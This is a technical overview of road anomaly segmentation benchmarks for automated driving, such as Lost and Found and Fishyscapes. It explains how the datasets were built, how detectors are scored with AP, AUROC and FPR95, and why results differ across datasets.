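# Road anomaly segmentation benchmarks: how they were built and what they showed

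## Fixed-class segmentation and how anomaly detectors are scored

Road anomaly segmentation is a computer vision task in automated driving. Given a camera image of a street, a detector must mark every pixel belonging to a kind of object that the car's perception model never learned to recognise, such as a deer or a tyre lying in the lane. Researchers compare detectors on benchmarks, which are sets of test images with hand-made labels and a common scoring rule. *Lost and Found* (Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues, 2016) introduced the first public dataset devoted to lost cargo on the road. Fishyscapes and BDD-Anomaly followed in 2019 and SegmentMeIfYouCan in 2021. Researchers still rely on them. For example, *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares detectors on Fishyscapes, SegmentMeIfYouCan and RoadAnomaly, a 2019 collection of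 web images.

### A fixed list of classes

The perception model behind the task performs semantic segmentation, assigning every pixel of an image to one class from a fixed list. For each pixel, the model computes one number per class. A final softmax step turns these numbers into probabilities that sum to one, and the model assigns the pixel to the most probable class.

In this field the list of classes usually comes from Cityscapes, the driving dataset that Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) introduced in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*. They filmed in 50 cities, mostly German, and deliberately avoided heavy rain and snow. They defined 30 classes but dropped the rarest, keeping 19 for evaluation. OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmseg.datasets.cityscapes* lists the 19: two for people (person and rider), six for vehicles (bicycle, motorcycle, car, bus, truck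 and train) and eleven for the surroundings (sky, vegetation, terrain, road, sidewalk, building, fence, wall, pole, traffic sign and traffic light). Annotators used the label void where they could not tell what they saw, and void pixels count neither in training nor in the score. Performance on the known classes is usually measured by mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, the number of correctly labelled pixels is divided by the number that either the network or the annotator gave to that class, and the results are averaged over the classes.

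When a tiger is on the road, the 19 probabilities still sum to one and the largest still determines the label, so the tiger has to be labelled as one of the 19 classes. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) shows a network that was then state of the art labelling a tiger "person" with high confidence. A lost tyre might be labelled as part of a car or, more dangerously, as road.

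Nothing in the training makes the network spread its probabilities evenly across the 19 classes when a pixel belongs to an unfamiliar object. The network learns only from pixels that belong to one of those classes, and training rewards confidence in the correct class. Its output on other pixels is a by-product of that training. Adding a twentieth class for "anything else" would not easily solve the problem, since it would require example images of objects outside the 19 classes.

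Whether an object counts as unknown therefore depends on the class list. Bogdoll, Uhlemeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, use the phrase "Cityscapes as normality" for the common convention that an anomaly is an object that fits none of the 19 Cityscapes classes. Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) point out in *SegmentMeIfYouCan* that a car in a colour absent from the training data is not an anomaly in this sense. An obstacle is any object on the drivable road, whether or not its class is on the list. In most of the benchmarks, "anomaly" and "out-of-distribution" mean the same thing, but Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, reserve "anomaly" for unusual examples of known classes and call unknown categories "out-of-distribution".

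### Scores, thresholds and errors

Besides class labels, an anomaly detector outputs an anomaly score for each pixel, with higher scores for pixels it estimates are more likely to be anomalous. The simplest score is one minus the largest softmax probability. Someone must then choose a threshold, and the detector flags every pixel that scores above it.

Comparing the flags with the labels gives four counts. True positives (TP) are anomalous pixels that the detector flags, and false negatives (FN) are anomalous pixels that it misses. False positives (FP) are normal pixels that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are normal pixels that it leaves alone. Three ratios follow:

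- recall, or true positive rate = TP / (TP + FN)
- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

Suppose the test data contain 10,000 road pixels, of which 20 are anomalous. A detector catches 19 of the 20 and wrongly flags 50 others. Its recall is 19/20, or 95%. Its false positive rate is 50/9,980, about 0.5%. Its precision is 19/69, about 28%, so nearly three of every four flagged pixels are false alarms. Accuracy would be useless here because this detector gets 99.5% of the pixels right, while a detector that never flags anything gets 99.8%.

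The benchmark's makers choose which pixels enter these counts. They leave out void pixels, which here means ambiguous pixels and any outside the region of interest (often the road surface). Shoeb and colleagues pool the remaining pixels of all test images before computing anything, instead of scoring each image and averaging. An animal that fills a third of one frame then affects the scores more than many distant boxes do, which is why SegmentMeIfYouCan adds scores that count objects.

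A single threshold shows only one compromise between misses and false alarms, so the standard measures sweep it from strict to loose. Plotting recall against the false positive rate gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. The area under it (AUROC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous pixel has a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Plotting precision against recall gives the precision-recall curve, and the area under that curve is the average precision (AP), which papers also write AUPRC:

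AP = ∫ precision d(recall) ≈ Σ (recallᵢ − recallᵢ₋₁) × precisionᵢ

where the sum runs over the thresholds from strict to loose. The other standard number, FPR95, is the lowest false positive rate at any threshold that reaches at least 95% recall. In the toy case it is 0.5%, provided that no stricter threshold also catches 19 of the 20.

### Why the benchmarks rank by AP

The toy detector would look excellent on a ROC plot, since 0.5% false positives and 95% recall is close to the perfect corner, but the plot wouldn't show its 28% precision. Blum and colleagues rejected ROC measures because normal pixels vastly outnumber anomalous ones. They ranked methods by AP and also reported FPR95 as the measure more relevant to safety. Chan and colleagues kept both. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, had made the same case for imbalanced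 data in biology.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the general rule. They prove that the two areas differ, apart from a constant set by the dataset, only in how they weight false positives:

AUROC = 1 − E[FPR]

AP = 1 − (share of normal pixels) × E[FPR / share of all pixels flagged]

E is the average over thresholds set at the scores of the anomalous pixels. A false positive lowers AP much more at a strict threshold than at a loose one, because the detector flags fewer pixels and the denominator is smaller. AP therefore mainly measures how free the top of the ranking is of false positives. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two measures should depend on the harm each kind of error does, not on the class imbalance. Where a miss does more harm than a false alarm, they want a measure that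 gives most weight to the positives with the lowest scores.

Their experiments concern fairness between groups of people, but the theorem also applies to pixels, and it is a reason not to evaluate a car's detector by AP alone. The most important obstacle may be one to which the detector gave low anomaly scores, and AP gives it the least weight. FPR95 partly addresses this because it is measured only at the far end of the ranking, but it doesn't cover the lowest-scoring 5% of anomalous pixels.

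### Why AP values from different datasets do not compare

At any threshold, a detector that assigns random scores flags the same fraction q of the anomalous pixels as of the normal ones. If a share π of all n scored pixels is anomalous, then TP = qπn and FP = q(1 − π)n, so precision is always π. The precision-recall curve is therefore a flat line at height π, and AP equals π. In the toy case, a random detector has an AP of 0.2%. Its AUROC is 0.5 and its FPR95 is 95%, regardless of π.

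Blum and colleagues included a random detector in their Fishyscapes results. It obtained an AP of 0.3% on their Lost & Found images and 2.5% on the Static set, where they had pasted objects into Cityscapes scenes. The second figure is close to the share of anomalous pixels in the Static set, which has roughly 45 million anomalous pixels and 1.8 billion normal ones. In *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026) repeated random predictions 100 times at each class ratio from 99:1 to 1:99. AP rose about linearly with the share of anomalies, while AUROC stayed centred on 0.5.

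Good detectors are subject to the same effect. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, writes precision as a function of recall, the false positive rate and the ratio r of anomalous to normal pixels:

precision = recall / (recall + FPR / r)

The toy detector, with 95% recall and a 0.5% false positive rate, has a precision of 28%. With the same error rates, its precision would be about 37% at the ratio of anomalous to normal pixels in RoadObstacle21, the obstacle set of SegmentMeIfYouCan. It would be 97% at the ratio in RoadAnomaly21, the companion set of web images, where large animals and vehicles make up 14% of the scored pixels.

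The size of the void region, which is excluded from scoring, also affects random AP. Chan and colleagues report that anomalous pixels cover 0.12% of the image area in both Lost and Found and RoadObstacle21. But the evaluation covers only about 15% of the image in Lost and Found and about 39% in RoadObstacle21, so random AP is near 0.8% on Lost and Found and 0.3% on RoadObstacle21.

The results of a plain softmax detector in the 2021 tests of Chan and colleagues show how easily this misleads. Its AP was 28.0% on RoadAnomaly21 and 5.6% on the Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation images, which looks like a collapse. Chance level is about 14% on RoadAnomaly21 and 0.3% on the Fishyscapes images, however, so the detector scored twice chance on the first and some twenty times chance on the second. FPR95 agrees with the second reading: 72.0% on RoadAnomaly21 against 40.5% on Fishyscapes. (Both results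 are poor by later standards. On RoadObstacle21, where softmax has an AP of 15.7%, Shoeb and colleagues list a best value of 95.1% in 2025.)

Changing the ratio of anomalous to normal pixels can also reverse the order of two detectors, as *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) warns. In a hypothetical example, detectors A and B are each measured at only two recall levels. At 50% recall, A wrongly flags 0.01% of normal pixels and B 0.1%. At 100% recall, A flags 5% and B 2%. With RoadAnomaly21's pixel ratio, the mean of the two precisions is 88% for A and 94% for B. With RoadObstacle21's ratio, the mean is 50% for A and 37% for B. When anomalies are plentiful, both detectors have nearly perfect precision at 50% recall, so the difference at 100% recall determines their order. When anomalies are rare, both have very low precision at 100% recall, and the larger difference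 at 50% recall determines the order.

So AP should be reported with its chance level, and detectors can be compared reliably only on the same images with the same void region. Williams's formula can convert results to a common ratio of anomalous to normal pixels, but this requires the whole precision-recall curve, not just the published AP. FPR95 does not depend on that ratio, but its values are still not fully comparable across benchmarks, because the normal pixels may cover only bare road in one and a whole street, including shop fronts and sky, in another.

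According to *AD4AD* (2026), one limitation of RoadAnomaly21 and RoadObstacle21 is that every image contains an anomaly. In ordinary driving, almost no frame does. By Williams's formula, precision falls towards zero as anomalies become rarer, unless the false positive rate is exactly zero.

### The benchmarks in overview

The table covers the camera benchmarks. It lists 1,068 test frames for Lost and Found, as in the original paper, but Chan and colleagues count 1,203. Fishyscapes also has a third part, Web, for which its makers planned to paste newly found objects into Cityscapes images every three months. The two video sets come from *Two Video Data Sets for Tracking and Retrieval* (Maag and colleagues, 2022). *OoDIS* (Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) adds new labels to existing images so that each object has its own mask.

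Newer benchmarks use the points of a laser scanner (lidar) instead of pixels. *DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) provides 3,759 test frames with real objects, some recorded at night or in rain and snow, and scores detectors with AUROC, AP and FPR95 over points. The paper lists two predecessors: STU (2025), with real objects in clear daytime weather, and LIDO (2026), which inserts synthetic objects into real scans.

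| Benchmark | Year | Test images | Real or synthetic | What the labels mark | Test labels hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | 2016 | 1,068 | real, staged objects | obstacles and free road | no |
| Fishyscapes Static | 2019 | 1,000 | synthetic, pasted objects | anomalies anywhere in the image | yes |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 2019 | 275 | real, staged objects | anomalies against the full scene | yes |
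| BDD-Anomaly | 2019 | 810 | real | motorcycles, trains and bicycles, treated as unknown | no |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 2021 | 100 | real, from the web | anomalies anywhere in the image | yes |
| RoadObstacle21 | 2021 | 327, plus 85 at night or in extreme weather | real, staged objects | obstacles on the road | yes |
| Street Obstacle Sequences | 2022 | 1,129 frames from 20 videos | real, staged objects | each obstacle on the road | no |
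| CARLA-WildLife | 2022 | 1,210 frames from 26 videos | synthetic, simulator | each obstacle on the road | no |
| OoDIS | 2024 | 787, from three earlier sets | real | each anomalous object, with mask and box | yes |

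## Lost and Found: staged small obstacles on the road

Lost and Found, the oldest of these benchmarks, began in a stereo-vision project at the carmaker Daimler. Pinggera and colleagues had built a detector for small objects on the road, but there was no public dataset to test it on. To show why the work mattered, they cited a 2004 report of 25,000 US crashes a year due to road debris, and about 150 US deaths in 2011 in accidents involving lost cargo. Such objects rarely appear in ordinary driving footage, so the team put them on the road and drove towards them.

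### How Daimler staged the scenes

The team recorded 112 stereo video sequences in 13 places around Stuttgart, mostly housing areas, car parks and industrial estates. They looked for uneven roads, changing surfaces, strong changes of light and other difficult conditions. The 37 types of obstacle include a pallet, a football, a tyre and a child's ride-on car, and some of them move. Annotators labelled every tenth frame, 2,104 in all. They traced the obstacles finely, outlined the free road coarsely and left the rest of the scene unlabelled, so a false alarm on a house front does not lower a detector's score.

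The training and validation part has 1,036 frames from eight of the places. The test part has 1,068 frames from the other five, with 35 types of object. Nine of these types do not occur in the training part, so for a detector trained on that part, the other 26 were in its training data.

Pinggera and colleagues treated some very flat objects, lower than 5 cm, as harmless and left them out of their results. A board lying flat on the road therefore does not count as a hazard, however unfamiliar it looks. This suits detectors that measure shape, but most later detectors look for unfamiliar appearance and may well flag the board.

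### Road plane or obstacle plane

A stereo camera takes two pictures from slightly different positions, and near objects shift more between the pictures than far ones. The shift in pixels, called disparity, is

disparity = focal length × distance between the lenses / distance to the object

Daimler's camera had a focal length of 2,300 pixels and lenses 21 cm apart. This gives a disparity of about 24 pixels at 20 m but less than 5 at 100 m, where a one-pixel error changes the estimated distance by roughly 20 m. Older detectors computed a depth map from the disparities and searched it for things that stick up, but the map is often too noisy to find small, distant objects this way.

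Pinggera and colleagues used the depth map only as a starting point and went back to the pixels themselves. For each small patch of the left image, their algorithm does the following:

1. It supposes that the patch shows road, and searches for the roughly level plane (within 25 degrees) that best predicts what the right camera sees. The best plane is the one with the smallest squared differences in brightness.
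2. It supposes that the patch shows an obstacle, and runs the same search over roughly upright planes (within 45 degrees).
3. It reports an obstacle if the upright plane fits sufficiently better:

ln p(pixels | best obstacle plane) − ln p(pixels | best road plane) > ln γ

Here γ is the threshold. Patches with too little texture yield no decision.

The algorithm has to measure a small difference in disparity. On a flat road, disparity shrinks steadily towards the top of the patch, while on an upright surface it stays constant. If the camera is 1.2 m above the road, the road's disparity changes by 0.21/1.2, or 0.175 pixels, per image row. A 5 cm obstacle at 20 m is about six rows high, so the disparities of the two planes differ by about one pixel at its top edge. At 40 m, they differ by half a pixel over three rows.

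The test needs no training examples, so a new kind of object is no harder to detect than a familiar one of the same shape and texture. It also doesn't need a model of the whole road, because it treats each patch separately. A competing method that first fits one surface to the entire road failed on the test scenes when it got the road's profile wrong. A simplified version of the test, with two parameters per plane, cut the core computation from about 500 to 50 milliseconds per image. The last step groups the detected points into stixels, which are narrow upright boxes.

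The detector found obstacles only 5 cm high at a distance of 20 m, with few false positives. But in one of the scenes that Pinggera and colleagues chose as illustrations, neither their method nor any other found a low square timber.

### Counting each obstacle equally

In a score that pools all pixels, a crate counts about 25 times as much at 10 m as at 50 m, although the car has time to avoid it only at 50 m. Pinggera and colleagues plotted pixel-level ROC curves but warned that large objects bias them and that readers should be careful when using them to compare methods.

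They therefore added a measure called instance intersection, which is the share of each obstacle's labelled pixels that the detector's stixels cover, averaged with equal weight for every obstacle. They plotted it against the number of false stixels per frame, counting a stixel as false if more than half of it overlaps labelled free road. The stereo test reached about 0.4 at three false stixels per frame, well above two older geometric methods. This means the stixels covered about 40% of the average obstacle's area, not that they found 40% of the obstacles. The new measure also showed that halving the image resolution to save time hurt detection of the smallest, most distant objects, which the pixel curves had not shown.

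Bogdoll and colleagues call this measure very method-specific because it assumes the detector outputs stixels. SegmentMeIfYouCan later kept the equal weighting but applied it to connected groups of flagged pixels, which any segmentation method can produce.

### Adding a neural network

Later in 2016, an overlapping Daimler team combined the stereo test with deep learning in *Detecting Unexpected Obstacles for Self-Driving Cars* (Ramos, Gehrig and colleagues, 2016). They trained a network on Lost and Found and Cityscapes to sort pixels into free road, unexpected obstacles and background. Cars and pedestrians counted as background, since ordinary perception software should already handle them. The network was meant to learn context, because lost cargo comes in every shape but is small and surrounded by road.

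For each candidate stixel, the system computes three probabilities that an obstacle is there: *a* from the network, *b* from the stereo test and *c* from the depth map. It treats them as independent and combines them by Bayes' rule:

p = abc / (abc + (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c))

With values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, p is 0.24/0.28, or 0.86, which is above the threshold of 0.7 that Ramos and colleagues used. In the formula, they deliberately set the prior probability of an obstacle at 50% to favour detection, although the true figure in the dataset is below 1%.

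They also measured the distance and height of every labelled object. Most are 10 to 70 m away, and the farthest in the test set is at 110 m. Instead of instance intersection, they reported how many objects each method found:

| Method | Objects found | False stixels per frame | Frames with a false stixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stixels from one road model | 17.7% | 41.6 | 60.0% |
| Stereo test | 55.4% | 0.57 | 28.0% |
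| Network | 73.8% | 0.10 | 5.3% |
| Both must agree | 42.1% | 0.01 | 0.3% |
| Either is enough | 84.1% | 0.67 | 30.4% |
| Bayesian fusion | 82.8% | 0.50 | 24.4% |

Ramos and colleagues emphasise that fusion finds 50% more objects than the stereo test, with 13% fewer false stixels. Compared with the network alone, fusion raises the detection rate by nine percentage points but produces almost five times as many false stixels.

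The scoring was lenient too. An object counted as found once a single stixel lay mostly on it, which the team admitted was optimistic. False stixels within 10 pixels of a real object did not count as false alarms, and this rule alone reduced the stereo test's false alarms from about 5 per frame to 0.5. The rates also combine the nine new types of object with the 26 that the network could have learned in training, so they don't show how well it detects unfamiliar objects.

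The team had picked unusually hard scenes, and in practice they reported one false alarm every 2 km. At 50 km/h that is one about every two and a half minutes, far too many if the car braked for each. Later benchmarks score pixels or connected regions, so they have no direct equivalent of these rates.

### The NoKnown subset

Most later researchers have used Lost and Found for a different task. They apply a detector to single colour images, using a network trained on Cityscapes and never on the staged obstacles. Fishyscapes relabelled a selection of the images. Chan and colleagues kept the original labels but removed test images with invalid labels and those in which the obstacle is a child or a bicycle, since both appear in Cityscapes. Their subset, LostAndFound test-NoKnown, has 1,043 of the 1,203 test images and contains 1,709 components, or connected groups of obstacle pixels. There are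 far fewer physical objects, because each appears in many frames of the same video.

In their 2021 tests, the road inpainting method had the highest AP on this subset, 83.0%, compared with 30.1% for plain softmax. But it still missed 631 of the 1,709 components under the most lenient overlap rule, and no other method missed fewer. Its FPR95 was 35.7%, much worse than SynBoost's 4.6%, although SynBoost had a slightly lower AP. Detectors have improved since then. On RoadObstacle21, which tests the same task on more varied roads, the best AP rose from 85.1% in those tests to 95.1% by 2025.

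### Why the published counts disagree

The higher of the two test-frame counts, 1,203 rather than 1,068, matches the files that people download. The dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, lists 1,036 training and 1,203 test images, or 2,239 in total, but its description still gives the old total of 2,104, as does the readme that Pinggera and colleagues supplied with the data. The released test set therefore has 135 more images than its documentation lists, and nobody seems to have explained where they came from. Checking is awkward now because the original website is down and the licence forbids redistribution, although an unofficial copy circulates.

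The figures for the number of object types are 37, 42 and 9. The 37 in the original paper are the 28 types in the training part plus the nine that appear only in the test part. Bogdoll and colleagues count 42. Their categories include humans and harmless objects, which probably accounts for the extra five, but neither publication reconciles the two numbers.

Chan and colleagues list nine object types in the test set, or seven after filtering. Nine is the number of test types that don't appear in the training part, so they may have taken the wrong figure from the original paper, or they may have grouped similar objects together. They don't say. Their table also lists 13 scenes for the test set, but that is the 2016 figure for the whole dataset, and only five of those scenes belong to the test part.

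Chan and colleagues argue that Lost and Found lacks variety, saying it has nine obstacle types compared with 31 in their own RoadObstacle21. By the original count, the Lost and Found test set has 35. Their other criticisms, that the roads look alike and that many frames are nearly identical, do not depend on the number of types.

### The Small Obstacle dataset

In *LiDAR guided Small obstacle Segmentation* (2020), Singh, Kamireddypalli and colleagues in Hyderabad, India, used a different sensor setup, pairing a single camera with a lidar. They recorded 15 sequences and labelled 2,927 images with three classes: small obstacle, road and off-road. They also released a synthetic companion set made in a driving simulator.

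Singh and colleagues used a cheap lidar with 16 beams. Neighbouring beams are two degrees apart, or about 70 cm at a distance of 20 m, so all of them can miss a small object. The researchers therefore turned the lidar readings into a map of where an obstacle seemed likely and fed this map to the segmentation network along with the image. The system found 73% of obstacles within 50 m, and between 60% and 63% over all distances.

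On their project page, *Multi-modal perception for small obstacles*, the team justify the lidar by its 75 m range and understate the range of stereo depth in Lost and Found, which they say was limited to 20 m. Pinggera and colleagues reported finding the very smallest obstacles at that distance. Ramos and colleagues used the same stereo data to measure objects out to 110 m in the test set, though less accurately at long range.

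Detectors that use only the camera do very badly on these images. Chan and colleagues ran eight of them on the test part. By their count it has 491 images (the original paper has 460), with only two scenes and six types of object. The best detector, SynBoost, had an AP of 12.5% and missed 1,009 of 1,203 components under the most lenient rule. Many of the images are dark or blurred, and in some a person can barely see the obstacle. Chan and colleagues concluded that the dataset is a poor test of cameras alone, which is fair, since its makers chose those conditions to show what a second sensor adds. In later work on lidar, *LOGOS* (2026) segments tiny obstacles without a camera.

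### Roads that do not look like Cityscapes

In their road inpainting paper, *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them*, Lis, Honari and colleagues (2020) objected instead that the streets in Lost and Found resemble those in Cityscapes, on which the detectors train. They collected 160 images of their own, 105 in daylight and 55 during snowfall, in seven scenes with rougher and more varied road surfaces. They labelled each obstacle and the approximate outline of the drivable area, and scored only the pixels inside that outline.

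Their detector cuts a square out of the road, fills the hole with texture from its surroundings and repeats this across the whole road. An obstacle inside the square usually disappears. A second network compares the original with the filled-in image and identifies the differences that indicate an obstacle. The team trained it on Cityscapes scenes into which they had pasted people, vehicles and traffic signs as stand-ins for small obstacles.

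On the new daylight images, the method had an AP of 84.7%. An older detector, learned embedding density, flags pixels whose features inside the network are rare in Cityscapes. It had the best AP of the earlier methods, 71.7%, on the Fishyscapes Lost & Found test images. On the new roads, its AP fell to 2.3% and its FPR95 rose from 6.7% to 27.8%, apparently because it treated unfamiliar asphalt as an anomaly.

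The same problem affects design choices. Lis and colleagues blurred their training images and added noise to make the network less sensitive to rough surfaces. Without the blur, AP fell from 84.7% to 80.5% on their own images but rose from 84.8% to 86.0% on the Fishyscapes test images, where the roads are mostly smooth. In snow, both the noise and the blur hurt performance, and the method's AP was only 55.3%.

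When Lis and colleagues skipped the erasing step and gave the comparison network the original image twice, AP on the daylight images was still 81.9%, so most of the performance came from training on pasted obstacles. On the Fishyscapes test images, FPR95 was 99.1% when the road area came from the segmentation network and 1.0% when it came from the labels. The segmentation network had left some obstacles outside the road area, which the detector did not check, so the detector could not reach 95% recall without flagging nearly everything. This may also explain road inpainting's poor FPR95 on the NoKnown subset. Lis and colleagues argue that missing obstacles outside the detected road is harmless because the car will not drive there.

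The team's images cover only seven scenes, and the team designed its detector with rough roads in mind. The detector's lead on these images is therefore weaker evidence than the older method's sharp drop in performance. The 105 daylight images later made up about a third of RoadObstacle21.

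## Fishyscapes: pasted objects compared with real ones

Staging obstacles on real roads is slow, and it gave Lost and Found only a few dozen types of object. For most of Fishyscapes, Blum and colleagues instead pasted objects into existing Cityscapes images. They kept most test images secret to prevent overfitting. If a benchmark's normal images and anomalies are both public, a team can train a classifier to tell them apart, and a high score then doesn't show that the classifier can detect other objects. They also included one set of real images to expose detectors that respond to traces of the pasting.

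### How the three datasets were made

For Fishyscapes Static, the team cut objects out of Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs with outlined objects. They used 12 classes that do not occur in Cityscapes: aeroplane, bird, boat, bottle, cat, chair, cow, dog, horse, sheep, sofa and television monitor. They pasted these at random sizes and positions, avoiding only the visible part of the recording car. Mammals are more likely to appear in the lower half of the image, and birds and aeroplanes in the upper half. The backgrounds are public, so an entrant could cheat by comparing each test image with the original to find the pasted object. To prevent this, the team added synthetic fog to the backgrounds of some images. The 30 public validation images and 1,000 hidden test images contain different objects.

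For Fishyscapes Web, a script searches the internet for recently uploaded pictures with transparent backgrounds, and a person removes unsuitable ones, such as those with decorative borders. The organisers planned to make a new version every three months. Teams submit an executable program, so the organisers can run old entries on images created after submission. A detector overfitted to the earlier objects should do worse on the new images.

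Web pictures vary more in colour and lighting than Pascal VOC photographs, so they need more blending. By June 2019 the procedure had these steps:

1. Soften the object's outline with a narrow transparent edge.
2. Shift its brightness towards the average of the pixels it covers.
3. Shift its colours towards those of the Cityscapes image.
4. Add motion blur, and a second blur that depends on the object's position in the image.
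5. Add colour noise and a glow that imitates overexposure.

Both kinds of blur were new in June, and the March version had adjusted the colours differently.

The third set, Fishyscapes Lost & Found, uses real images from Lost and Found. The original labels cover only the obstacles and the road, so Blum and colleagues labelled the whole scene: obstacles as anomalies, everything in the Cityscapes classes as normal, and the rest as void. As a result, a false alarm on a house front lowers the score. They removed sequences in which the obstacle is a child or a bicycle, thinned out the repetitive frames, and kept 100 images for public validation and 275 for the hidden test. The validation and test images come from different places.

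### Learned embedding density

Blum and colleagues' own detector performed best on Static and on the March 2019 version of Web. Each layer of a segmentation network represents every small patch of an image by a vector of numbers, called an embedding. The team assumed that an unfamiliar object would produce embeddings that are rare among those of the training images. To measure rarity, they used a normalizing flow to estimate the probability density of the embeddings.

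A normalizing flow is an invertible function g that turns each embedding z into a vector η of the same length. Training adjusts g until the vectors η from the training images follow a standard Gaussian distribution, whose density is easy to compute. The density of the original embedding is then

log p(z) = log p(η) + log |det(dg/dz)|, where η = g(z)

The last term corrects for how much g stretches or squeezes the space around z. In one dimension, for example, g could be (z − μ)/σ. Its derivative is 1/σ, and the formula gives the normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The flow in Fishyscapes can fit much more complicated distributions because it stacks 32 steps. Each step leaves some of the numbers unchanged and computes from them how much to scale and shift the others, so both the inverse and the determinant take little computation.

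The team trained the flow to minimise the average of −log p(z) over the embeddings of the Cityscapes training images, about 22 million embeddings for a typical layer. On a test image, −log p(z) is the anomaly score. The paper's "minimum NLL" (negative log-likelihood) version uses a separate flow for each of several layers, subtracts each layer's average training score to put the scores on a common scale, and takes the lowest result. A pixel therefore gets a high score only if its embeddings are rare at every layer used.

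### Why AP fell from 62% to 4%

The table gives AP in per cent for this detector and three others. Nearest-neighbour density also measures how rare an embedding is, but by comparing it with stored training examples. The void classifier has an extra output class, trained on the void pixels of Cityscapes. Bayesian DeepLab measures how much predictions vary when parts of the network are randomly switched off.

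| Detector | Static | Web, March 2019 | Web, June 2019 | Lost & Found | Lower limit for Lost & Found at unchanged error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Embedding density, minimum | 62.1 | 78.9 | 41.9 | 4.3 | 16 |
| Nearest-neighbour density | 44.0 | 50.4 | 36.5 | 3.5 | 8 |
| Void classifier | 45.0 | 52.9 | 56.8 | 10.3 | 9 |
| Bayesian DeepLab | 48.7 | 52.1 | 54.7 | 9.8 | 10 |

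The last column is a calculation from the published scores. Anomalous pixels are much rarer in the real images, which lowers AP even at unchanged error rates. Williams's formula cannot give the exact fall without the whole precision-recall curve, but AP alone gives a lower limit:

AP on the rarer set ≥ AP / (AP + k(1 − AP))

Here AP is a fraction between 0 and 1, and k is the factor by which the ratio of anomalous to normal pixels shrinks, which is about 8.5 from Static to Lost & Found. The limit holds because AP is precision averaged over recall, and the converted precision is a convex function of the original precision.

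The void classifier's AP fell from 45.0% on pasted objects to 10.3% on real ones. The greater rarity of anomalies in the real images could account for the whole fall. The classifier's FPR95, which does not depend on rarity, rose only from 19.4% to 22.1%. Embedding density, however, made more errors on the real images. Its AP fell from 62.1% to 4.3%, whereas rarity alone could have lowered it to 16% at the lowest, and its FPR95 rose from 17.4% to 47.2%.

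The change between the March and June versions of Web is the best test of whether embedding density had been detecting traces of the pasting. Its AP fell from 78.9% to 41.9% when the blending improved, and nearest-neighbour density also did worse. The objects were new as well, but they can't have been much harder in general, because the void classifier and Bayesian DeepLab both improved slightly. The embedding methods seem to have been relying on something that the better blending removed, perhaps the unnatural sharpness of the pasted objects. Embedding density's FPR95 on the June images was 47.1%, almost the same as on the real ones.

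But embedding density does detect real objects too. Shoeb and colleagues list an AP of 61.7% for it on the NoKnown subset of Lost and Found, where scoring covers only the road and the obstacles on it. Lis and colleagues, who also focused on the road surface, measured 71.7% on Fishyscapes Lost & Found images. The AP of 4.3% comes from scoring the whole scene, so many of the false positives probably lie beside the road. The example images that Blum and colleagues examined support this explanation. Detectors raised false alarms where the places Daimler filmed look unlike the Cityscapes streets, and the segmentation network often mislabelled the same areas.

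The objects are also small, so they are harder to detect and make up a smaller share of the pixels. Chan and colleagues found that they vary much less in size and position than the objects in RoadAnomaly21.

Dirichlet DeepLab, whose training is meant to distinguish unfamiliar objects from noisy or ambiguous inputs, had a slightly higher AP on the real images than on the pasted objects. It scored 31.3% on Static and 34.3% on Lost & Found, the best result on the real images in 2019. But its FPR95 on Lost & Found was 47.4%, so it was still far from usable.

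### PEBAL: good on Fishyscapes, poor on new roads

Tian, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes*, introduced a detector called PEBAL that trains on pasted objects. They cut objects out of COCO, another general photo dataset, and pasted them into Cityscapes images as stand-ins for anomalies. Their anomaly score is the energy of a pixel:

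E = −log Σ exp(f)

where f is the network's raw output for a class, before softmax, and the sum runs over the 19 classes. Energy is low when at least one class has a high output. Training pushes it below −12 on normal pixels and above −6 on the pasted objects. The network also has a twentieth output, with which it can decline to choose any of the known classes. Using this output costs a penalty of E², so it costs 144 at an energy of −12 but only 36 at −6. The network therefore learns to abstain where the energy is already high.

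On the hidden Fishyscapes test images, PEBAL had an AP of 92.4% on Static and 44.2% on Lost & Found, with FPR95 of 1.7% and 7.6%. Its AP on Lost & Found, which contains real objects, was the highest among the methods Tian and colleagues listed. An older detector, also trained with outlier images, had a higher AP on Static, 96.8%, but reached only 31.3% on Lost & Found. If its error rates had been the same on both datasets, its AP on Lost & Found would have been at least about 78%, so its Static score was a very poor guide to its performance on real objects.

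PEBAL's AP on RoadObstacle21 is 4.98%, according to Shoeb and colleagues, down from 44.2% on Fishyscapes Lost and Found. The fall is probably due to the roads, because RoadObstacle21 has more varied surfaces, including snow, while Lost and Found looks much more like Cityscapes. Both sets contain real, staged objects, so a change from synthetic to real images can't explain the fall. Anomalous pixels are also about equally rare in both, since a random detector gets about 0.3% on each. On the original Lost and Found test images, where only the road is scored, PEBAL reached 78.3%. Embedding density has the same weakness as PEBAL, with an AP of 0.82% on RoadObstacle21.

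Detectors trained on pasted objects can still do well on real ones. RbA, a later detector that also uses COCO objects, reaches 95.1% on RoadObstacle21. But such training makes Fishyscapes Static a dubious test. Shoeb and colleagues left it out of their survey because its anomalies resemble the training examples, so a detector may score well by recognising pasted objects in general.

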